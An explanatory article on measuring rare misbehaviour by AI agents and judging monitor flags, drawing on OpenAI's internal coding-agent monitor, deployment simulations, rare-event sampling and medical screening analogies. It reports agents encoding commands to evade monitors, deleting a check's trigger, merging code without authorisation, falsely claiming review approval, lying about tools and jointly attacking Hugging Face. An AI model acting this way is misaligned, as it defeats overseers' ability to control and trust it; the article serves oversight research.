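In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a monitor that reads nearly all the work of the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, with access to the agents' reasoning and actions. Over tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task), it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity.

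If "tens of millions" is read cautiously as ten million, the highest alert goes off in fewer than one trajectory in 3.3 million. The table above gives the resulting limits on prevalence. The most severe cases occur in fewer than one trajectory in 3 million if the monitor catches 90% of them, and in fewer than one in 33,000 if it catches 1%.

OpenAI's evidence for the monitor's sensitivity was that it had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as behaviour they hadn't reported. Employees can only report what they notice, so this doesn't show how well the monitor would catch an agent that was hiding sabotage. The monitor could be least sensitive in the cases that matter most, because a model disposed to sabotage might also fail to report sabotage by a copy of itself. Adding other models as monitors helps only if they catch cases the first one misses.

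The moderate alerts amount to a flag rate of about 0.01%. That rate alone can't show that any of them were correct, because a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce as many alerts even with no real cases. But the examples OpenAI found include agents that encoded commands to get past monitors, so some of the monitor's flags were correct. People could also read all 1,000 alerts, which would show how many were real and whether the monitor had rated any severe case as moderate, but not how many cases it missed.

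The absence of highest-severity alerts also limits the rate of false alarms at that level. If harmless trajectories set off the highest alert more often than once in 3.3 million, the monitor would probably have raised at least one. Even if it caught only 10% of the highest-severity cases, its likelihood ratio at that level would be at least 330,000, compared with 90 for the monitor in the running example. If one trajectory in a million contained behaviour of the highest severity, a first alert would be at least 25% likely to be correct. That probability depends on the assumed sensitivity and base rate. The absence of alerts isn't enough to determine it, because it puts the same upper limit on the rate of true alerts as on the rate of false ones.

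These limits apply only to the conditions the monitor sampled, which were everyday coding tasks for OpenAI's staff. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This doesn't contradict the clean record in March, because the agents had a different task in a different setting.

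The incident also shows why trajectories may not be independent trials. More than half the agents in one test took part in the attack because they shared a setting and could influence each other. If the setting largely determines whether agents misbehave, the number of settings matters more than the number of trajectories. Ten million clean trajectories from 50 settings would show only that fewer than about 6% of settings lead to the behaviour.

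The definition of a severe case also matters. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors in about 2% of them, and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2%. Some agents merged code into the main version of a project without authorisation, or falsely claimed that review agents had approved it. Each of these 2% rates is about 200 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts. The figures come from different methods and definitions, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong. But anyone using OpenAI's count of zero at its highest severity level needs to know what that level covers.

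### Simulating a deployment before release

Before release, a developer has no real conversations with the new model to monitor. Purpose-written tests may not resemble ordinary use, and models can often recognise them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or tests. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, and 5.4% of those from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a clean result may not carry over to real use.

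The OpenAI researchers start instead with real conversations that users had with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. Graders based on GPT-5 Thinking then count known kinds, and the researchers use the resulting rates as forecasts. After release, they check the forecasts by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated transcripts as tests, close to the percentage for real transcripts.

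The study covered 20 categories of behaviour and about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4, the most recent model, after its release but before looking at the outcomes. The table shows flagged responses per 100,000 for five of the categories.

| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate after release |
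|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate was forecast to fall but instead tripled, ending up 21 times higher than forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

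OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that forecasts across the models were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. In the categories where a comparison was possible, a rate changed by at least half 13 times. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, while tests made of prompts that had caused trouble before predicted 7.

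A forecast that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. Rates changed by at least half in 11 categories, and the simulation did better in 8 of those. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so the simulation is most useful as a warning that one might.

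Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and found none in an audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. If a type never occurred in a sample that size, the rule of three would put its prevalence below about 0.0004%. The researchers claimed only that no new type had a prevalence of 0.003% or more, a limit nearly seven times higher. They assumed that the audit would detect any type that appeared at least ten times, but might miss a rarer one. They also allowed for up to ten new types and divided the 5% risk of error among them, which left 0.5% for each. The chance that a type appears fewer than ten times drops to 0.5% only when its expected number of appearances is about 20, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286%.

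The claim depends on the audit never missing a type of misbehaviour that appears ten times. The only evidence for this is one success in hindsight, when the audit of a simulated deployment found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where it was fairly common. If the audit recognised only one instance in ten, and needed to recognise ten, the limit would rise to about 0.03%. Even at 0.003%, a type of misbehaviour would appear about 30,000 times in a billion responses.

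OpenAI gives a different limit for the simulation itself and doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 responses contains one instance on average, but 37% of such samples contain none.

The graders' false positives affect these figures too. Because the forecast and the later rate both depend on the same grader, they can agree even if both are wrong. False positives can also make a change in the true rate look smaller than it is, and may have done so in OpenAI's comparison of o3 with gpt-5-thinking. Williams and colleagues describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect.

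Their results show that some of the graders must have very low false positive rates. One grader looked for signs in a model's reasoning that the model thought it was being tested, and flagged only 2.2 of GPT-5.4's responses per 100,000. Its false positive rate on those responses can't have been much higher than that. It flagged 10.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, so if its false positive rate is the same for both models, at least about four-fifths of those flags were correct.

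### Repeating the simulation with public conversations

People outside an AI company can't usually read its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They had five newer OpenAI models write the final response in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those responses with the rates in real use.

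Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private data. Williams and colleagues compared the two on three models and found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts across the five models were within a factor of about eleven of the real rate. With WildChat, GPT-5.1 did show calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the original conversations could not have contained anything like it.

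It did much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they give a model few opportunities to misbehave in these ways. A low rate on WildChat is therefore weak evidence about an agent that uses tools.

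Sheahan and Carroll put the smallest measurable rate at 0.001%, or one event in 100,000 responses, and note that a behaviour needs a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that many responses. The second figure follows from the rule of three and assumes that the grader catches every instance. If the grader missed half of them, the figure would be 0.006%.

### Forecasting from near misses

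A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of turning up in a simulation of one million. To estimate such a rate, a developer needs to learn something from the responses that didn't show the behaviour.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict rare behaviour by measuring how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response. A single response either contains instructions for making chlorine gas or doesn't, but the same query can produce different responses, and the probability that a given response is harmful might be one in a hundred or one in a billion. The researchers call this the elicitation probability. They extrapolate from the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set of queries.

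The extrapolation relies on a regular pattern, which is easiest to see with the probabilities written as powers of ten. In an invented example, the most dangerous 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the queries become ten times rarer. If this continues with each tenfold step, the exponent will be about 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. A developer who has tested 1,000 queries without seeing a harmful response can then predict that a set of 100,000 will include one that produces a harmful response 1.7% of the time.

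Jones and colleagues tested this with queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the score of the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, was too low 72% of the time. The simpler method gave too much weight to ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

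The method assumes that the queries in deployment come from the same population as those in the test. Users who adapt their queries to get round a model's refusals would break that assumption. It also assumes that the ten highest values already follow the pattern that holds for still higher ones. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue to billions of queries, but checking would have taken too much computation. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions.

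### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling estimates a rare event by drawing samples from a different source, in which the event is common, and correcting for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a certain query once in ten million attempts. A developer would need about 30 million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. An altered version of the model that gives harmful responses half the time produces plenty of examples within 1,000 attempts. The developer gives each response a weight to undo the alteration:

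weight = probability of the response under the original model / probability under the altered model

The estimated rate is the sum of the weights of the harmful responses, divided by the total number of responses sampled. In this example, half of the sampled responses are harmful and their average weight is one in 5 million, so the estimate is one in 10 million.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes altered models by steering a model's internal activity as it writes. The more the altered model differs from the original, the more the weights vary and the less precise the estimate. One remedy is to let the altered model write only the beginning of a response and have the original finish it.

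The altered model also has to produce the kinds of harm that the original produces. If most of the original's harmful responses were of a kind that the altered model hardly ever writes, the sample would usually contain none of them. The estimate would then be too low, and no one could tell this from the sample.

False positives remain a problem, because the method estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's responses, rightly or wrongly. In the example, harmless responses make up half of the altered model's output but nearly all of the original's, so they have an average weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly flagged one of them in a sample of 1,000, the estimate would jump from one in 10 million to about one in 500. A reviewer could spot the error because the response's weight would be far larger than those of correctly flagged responses, and could then check it by hand.

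Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use weighted samples without building an altered model. They studied a small model trained on children's stories and asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read, as scored by a formula based on the length of words and sentences. Their program repeatedly cuts a story short, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours high scores. The researchers later correct for this with weights. By generating about as much text as 4.2 million ordinary stories contain, they could estimate how often the model produces scores that are orders of magnitude too rare for ordinary sampling to find.

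Some estimates for the rarest scores changed substantially when the researchers ran the program for longer, so they think these estimates are probably right only to the nearest order of magnitude. Each result also applies to a single opening sentence. To get a rate for a deployed model, a developer would have to combine the results with a method that covers many queries, such as the one by Jones and colleagues.

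The stories with extreme scores were not sophisticated prose. In one, the name of a rhinoceros turned into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, which the formula treated as a very long word. A search guided by a score finds whatever raises the score, including false positives. This matters for dangerous behaviour because the program needs a score that rises gradually as a response gets closer to the behaviour. When the behaviour is either present or absent, researchers have to invent such a score and then check that the highest-scoring responses are instances of the behaviour.

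### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into steps that are each fairly common. At each level, a program discards the cases that fall short, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. It multiplies the shares that pass each level to get the final probability. If one in ten of the remaining cases passes each of nine levels, the final event has a probability of one in a billion, but the program never has to find anything rarer than one case in ten.

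Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to very small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event is a model choosing a particular token as the next one, which happens for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Earlier research had estimated the true probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. This gives only a rough value for the rarest events, since an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur about four times.

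The study compared splitting with two other methods, a form of importance sampling that searches for inputs and an older method that recombines parts of a model's internal activity. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that worked and gave an estimate of zero. The older method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting was less biased, though its errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was the most accurate on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate.

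Splitting also needs an assumption about the tail. The program varies numbers inside the model instead of real inputs, so it needs a description of which combinations real inputs would produce. Parulekar and Liu got one by fitting a standard statistical distribution to a sample of those combinations. For one type of input, the fitted distribution had the wrong tail, and some estimates were far too low. They found this by comparing the estimates with the true probabilities, which a developer trying to estimate the probability of a dangerous behaviour in a large model would not have.

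## How can a weak positive be strengthened, and when should it be acted on?

In the running example, a flag has a 0.9% chance of being correct. The developer can gather more evidence, which could raise or lower that figure, or decide that 0.9% already justifies some response.

### Testing the flagged cases again

The monitor flags 10,089 transcripts, of which 90 are real and 9,999 are false alarms. Suppose the developer runs a second monitor on only those transcripts, also with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it flags 81 of the 90 real instances and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. The share of twice-flagged transcripts that are real is 81 in 181, or 45%. The odds that a transcript is real were 1 to 111 after the first flag, and the second flag multiplies them by another 90. The second monitor also misses nine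 real instances that the first one caught, so together they miss 19 of the 100.

Independence here means that the second monitor is no more likely to flag a harmless transcript that the original flagged than any other harmless transcript, which is often untrue. If the second monitor repeats 30% of the original's false alarms, 3,000 of them remain, and only 81 of the 3,081 transcripts flagged by both monitors (2.6%) contain the behaviour.

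| Share of the false alarms that the second monitor repeats | False flags left | Likelihood ratio of the second flag | Probability that a twice-flagged transcript is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 90 | 45% |
| 5% | 500 | 18 | 14% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 90% | 8,999 | 1 | 0.9% |

Every row is consistent with the second monitor having a false positive rate of 1% across all harmless transcripts, so a developer who measured only that rate would not know which row applied. To find out, the developer has to run the second monitor on harmless transcripts that the original monitor flagged.

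Even an overlap that looks small can do this damage. Schoneberg and colleagues measure how far two tests err together on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means they make exactly the same mistakes. Two monitors that share 30% of their false alarms score only about 0.29. The tests can also overlap in the real instances they catch, since a case that is easy for one to detect may be easy for the other. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, when two tests err together, the second is more sensitive among cases the first has flagged. But even if the second monitor caught all 90 real instances, 3,000 repeated false alarms would leave only a 2.9% probability that a case flagged by both is real.

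Rerunning the original monitor usually adds the least evidence. If it always gives the same answer to the same transcript, a second flag has a likelihood ratio of 1. If its answers vary, reruns can remove errors due to chance, but not those due to something in the transcript. Suppose half of the false alarms come from transcripts that the monitor flags every time. However often the developer reruns it, about 5,000 false alarms remain, and the probability can't rise above 90 in 5,090, or 1.8%. A different monitor that looks for the same cues, such as certain words, is limited in a similar way. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* therefore recommends following a positive medical result with a different test where one exists.

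Published accuracy figures seldom show how tests' errors are related. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that manufacturers typically don't report this and that researchers commonly assume the errors are independent. When there are no data, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* suggests calculating the result for low, moderate and high correlation, as the table does.

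### Repeated testing for HIV

HIV programmes have long relied on serial testing. The World Health Organization requires each test to have a sensitivity of at least 99% and a specificity of at least 98%, and wants at least 99% of diagnoses to be correct. Its strategy, described in *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes*, was to require two positive tests in a row where at least 5% of adults had HIV, and three where fewer did.

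Bayes' rule gives nearly the same dividing line. A test that just meets the standard has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.02, or 49.5. Two independent positives multiply the odds by about 2,450, so the PPV exceeds 99% if the prevalence is above about 3.9%. At a prevalence of 1%, two positives give a PPV of 96% and three give 99.9%.

The tests also have to differ from each other. According to *A Commitment to HIV Diagnostic Accuracy*, false positives can come from a user's mistake, a manufacturing fault or antibodies that react with the test by accident. Repeating the same test carefully may correct the user's mistake, but the antibodies will still be in the blood and can react with it again.

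Different tests can share false positives too. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* combined results from real samples at six sites in sub-Saharan Africa. Several combinations fell short of 99%, even though the follow-up tests had high specificity. In Conakry, Guinea, combinations that included both the Determine and Vikia tests reached only 98.3%, apparently because both tests reacted to some of the same uninfected samples. The shortfall is small, but HIV programmes start from a far higher prevalence than 0.01% and use tests chosen for this purpose.

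As HIV programmes diagnose and treat more people, fewer of those who come for testing have an undiagnosed infection. *DETECTION OF NEW HIV CASES UNDER EPIDEMIC CONTROL* describes later guidance that recommends three tests whatever the national HIV rate.

AI developers also combine monitors. A comment under *How we monitor internal coding agents*, apparently written by someone at OpenAI, says the company checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. But models from one developer may make the same mistakes, so several flags could provide little more evidence than one.

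### What the other remedies cost

You can make a positive result more trustworthy by adding a second test, setting a stricter threshold, or testing only a higher-risk group, here the transcripts that users complained about. The next table compares these options.

| Method | Flags | Real instances among them | PPV | Real instances missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% | 10 |
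| Independent second monitor | 181 | 81 | 45% | 19 |
| Second monitor that repeats 30% of false alarms | 3,081 | 81 | 2.6% | 19 |
| Stricter threshold | 72 | 36 | 50% | 64 |
| Only transcripts with complaints | 28 | 18 | 64% | 82 |

The row for the stricter threshold uses the same bell-curve assumption as the COMPAS estimate. Under that assumption, the threshold at which half the flags are right catches only 36% of the real instances. A stricter threshold takes no extra work to run, but it adds no new evidence. It only keeps the cases that already looked worst and drops the rest.

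Selecting transcripts by complaint adds new evidence and gives the highest PPV in the table. But it also misses the most real instances, because users complained about only 20 of the 100. The developer learns almost nothing about the other 80, which may include sabotage that no user noticed.

An independent second monitor loses far fewer cases. It also reads only about 1% of the transcripts, so the developer can use a slower, more expensive model. The hard part is making its errors independent of the first monitor's, and the best way is to give it different information. If the first monitor reads what an agent wrote, the second could examine which files the agent changed.

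A reviewer can investigate further by reading the whole transcript, checking the system's logs and asking the user what happened. This can settle many cases, but reading all 10,089 flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

### Reviewers overlook what they rarely see

Human review is another imperfect test, with its own sensitivity and false positive rate. Its sensitivity can fall when real cases are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

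Experts also miss more cases when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. Cancer still made up only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work.

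The two settings differed in prevalence, but the radiologists also knew the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They could not run a comparison that differed only in prevalence, because radiologists would have noticed at once if half their patients had cancer.

The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures give likelihood ratios of 3.5 and 3.3, so a positive reading was about equally strong evidence in both settings. The radiologists seem mainly to have needed stronger evidence before giving a positive reading in the clinic. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications.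 When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean published results exaggerate the effect.

The researchers studied images, so miss rates may differ for people reading transcripts. But the prevalence is similar, because only 0.9% of the transcripts the monitor flags are real instances. If reviewers missed 30% of these, they would confirm 63 of the 90. If the developer first ran an independent second monitor, so that 45% of the remaining transcripts were real instances, and reviewers then missed only 12% of them, they would confirm 71 of the remaining 81. That is eight more than with human review alone, even though the second monitor discards nine real instances.

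A reviewer may also be looking for many kinds of misbehaviour, each much rarer than misbehaviour overall. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Several obvious remedies have failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, including making people wait before answering, splitting the display in two, and showing people which areas they had not yet looked at (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Having two people search the same images helped in some studies but not in others.

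Brief periods in which targets are common have worked better. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, gave screeners one set of bags with many threats among several sets with few. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in that set. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the improvement carried over when threats became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in earlier laboratory work, such bursts were the only one of seven remedies that helped, but they also raised false alarms.

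Becker and colleagues instead scattered known targets through the work and told participants afterwards whether they had found each one. In one experiment, students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and their detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% with no significant increase in false alarms. In another, where every planted target was the same letter, detection of the other letter did not improve. A developer could plant staged transcripts among the flagged ones in the same way, which would also measure the reviewers' sensitivity. The experiments suggest this would help mainly with misbehaviour that resembles the staged examples.

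Feedback can also make things worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where participants learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Kunar and colleagues gave untrained volunteers false feedback, telling them they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. The volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Emphasising the medical importance of the task also reduced misses.

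### Automated checks on 8,600 coding sessions

Developers can use a second AI model as the sceptical reader instead of a person. The 2026 study of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions did this while developing its judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The judge followed detailed written rules for two behaviours: weakening a review or monitoring process without the user's permission, and giving the user a falsely favourable account of the work. It also classed an instance as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

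The researchers tested the rules on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge had flagged as severe, and compared its decisions with a small set of sessions they had labelled themselves. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol examine each severe flag and write the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the judge. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rules again. The study found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions and severe misrepresentation in 1.8%.

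These steps should have removed many false positives, but the researchers did not publish the sensitivity or false positive rate of the finished judge. The 100 random sessions would have been too few to measure a very low false positive rate. Even if the judge had wrongly flagged none of them, the rate could still have been as high as about 3% by the rule of three, which is higher than the rates the study reports.

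The two figures are therefore flag rates, and the true prevalence could be lower or higher. If the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, a flag rate of 1.9% would imply a prevalence of 1.0%, and about half the flags would be correct. With the same sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the prevalence would be 2.0% and 95% of the flags would be correct. If the judge made no false positives but flagged only half the severe cases, the prevalence would be 3.8%.

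The judge probably missed some severe cases, because the rules barred it from calling a case severe when the evidence was unclear. The sceptical model could not find these because it read only sessions the judge had already flagged. It came from a different company, which may have made its errors less similar to the judge's. But it read the same transcripts and the judge's ruling, so the same details could have misled both.

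Some of the severe cases were clearly real. In one, an automatic check blocked an agent from making changes directly, and the agent deleted the trigger for the check. However, almost half of the severe cases of evasion came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user had set explicit rules for reviewing code. The 1.9% is therefore a poor guide to how often other users would encounter the behaviour.

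About 160 sessions had a severe flag for evasion, few enough for people to read them all and measure the PPV directly. METR's *MALT* (2025) can be used to measure sensitivity, as it contains 10,919 labelled transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. Researchers prompted some of the behaviour in it, so a judge's sensitivity on *MALT* may not match its sensitivity on ordinary sessions.

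### When a flag justifies action

Further tests can't always make a positive probably right, and they don't always need to. Let p be the probability that a flag is correct. Let c be the cost of pursuing a false alarm, and b the net benefit of pursuing a real instance, after subtracting the cost of doing so. Both compare pursuing the flag with ignoring it. The expected gain is:

p × b − (1 − p) × c

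This is positive when the odds, p / (1 − p), exceed c / b. Solving for p gives the rule:

pursue the flag if p > c / (c + b)

When a flag has a 0.9% chance of being correct, there are about 111 false alarms for each real instance. Acting on the flag is then worthwhile only if the benefit of acting on a real instance (b) is more than about 111 times the harm of acting on a false alarm (c). If a second monitor that repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms also flags the case, b has to be more than 37 times c. If the second monitor is independent of the first, b has to be more than 1.2 times c.

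Reading a transcript can easily meet the strictest of these conditions. If reading takes five minutes and finding a real instance saves 50 hours of repair work, the time saved is 600 times the time spent, so reading is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.17%. But if wrongly accusing someone does nine times as much harm as a correct accusation does good, p has to exceed 90% to justify an accusation, and even two independent flags leave it far below that. The dispute over suicide prediction was about the same contrast, between telephoning a patient and detaining one.

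Whether to shut down a service depends largely on the harm that would prevent. If a needless shutdown costs $1 million and stopping a real problem saves $20 million, the probability of a real problem, p, has to exceed 4.8%, so one flag is too little and two independent flags are enough. If the saving were $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.1%, and a single flag would be enough. But this rule only compares a shutdown with doing nothing. Reading the transcript first could avoid most of the 111 needless shutdowns for each real problem, and would be better unless serious harm could occur in the five minutes it takes.

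Reviewers' errors also change the calculation. If they overlook 30% of real instances, the average benefit of reading one falls from 50 hours to 35. If they also wrongly confirm 20% of false alarms, and each mistake leads to two hours of needless work, the average time lost to a false alarm rises from five minutes to 29. A flag is then worth reading only if its chance of being correct is above about 1.4%, which rules out a flag with a 0.9% chance. These error rates come from the clinic's radiologists, who were reading difficult cases, so a developer would need to measure its own reviewers' rates.

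A flag that passes the rule may still have to wait, because reviewers have limited time. A team with 100 hours can read 1,200 transcripts. If it picks them at random from the 10,089 flagged ones, it will read about 11 real instances. If a second monitor repeats 30% of the false alarms and the team picks from the transcripts that both monitors flagged, it will read about 32. If the second monitor's errors were independent of the first's, both would flag 181 transcripts, including 81 real instances, and the team could read them all in about 15 hours.

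A reviewer who pursues a false alarm also loses the chance to find something else in that time. When the flags differ in importance, the team should start with those that offer the greatest expected gain per hour. These may be flags that are unlikely to be correct but concern very serious behaviour. When the team is unsure how common the behaviour is, it also makes sense to check a few flags from each new batch early, because the results help the team decide how many more to read.
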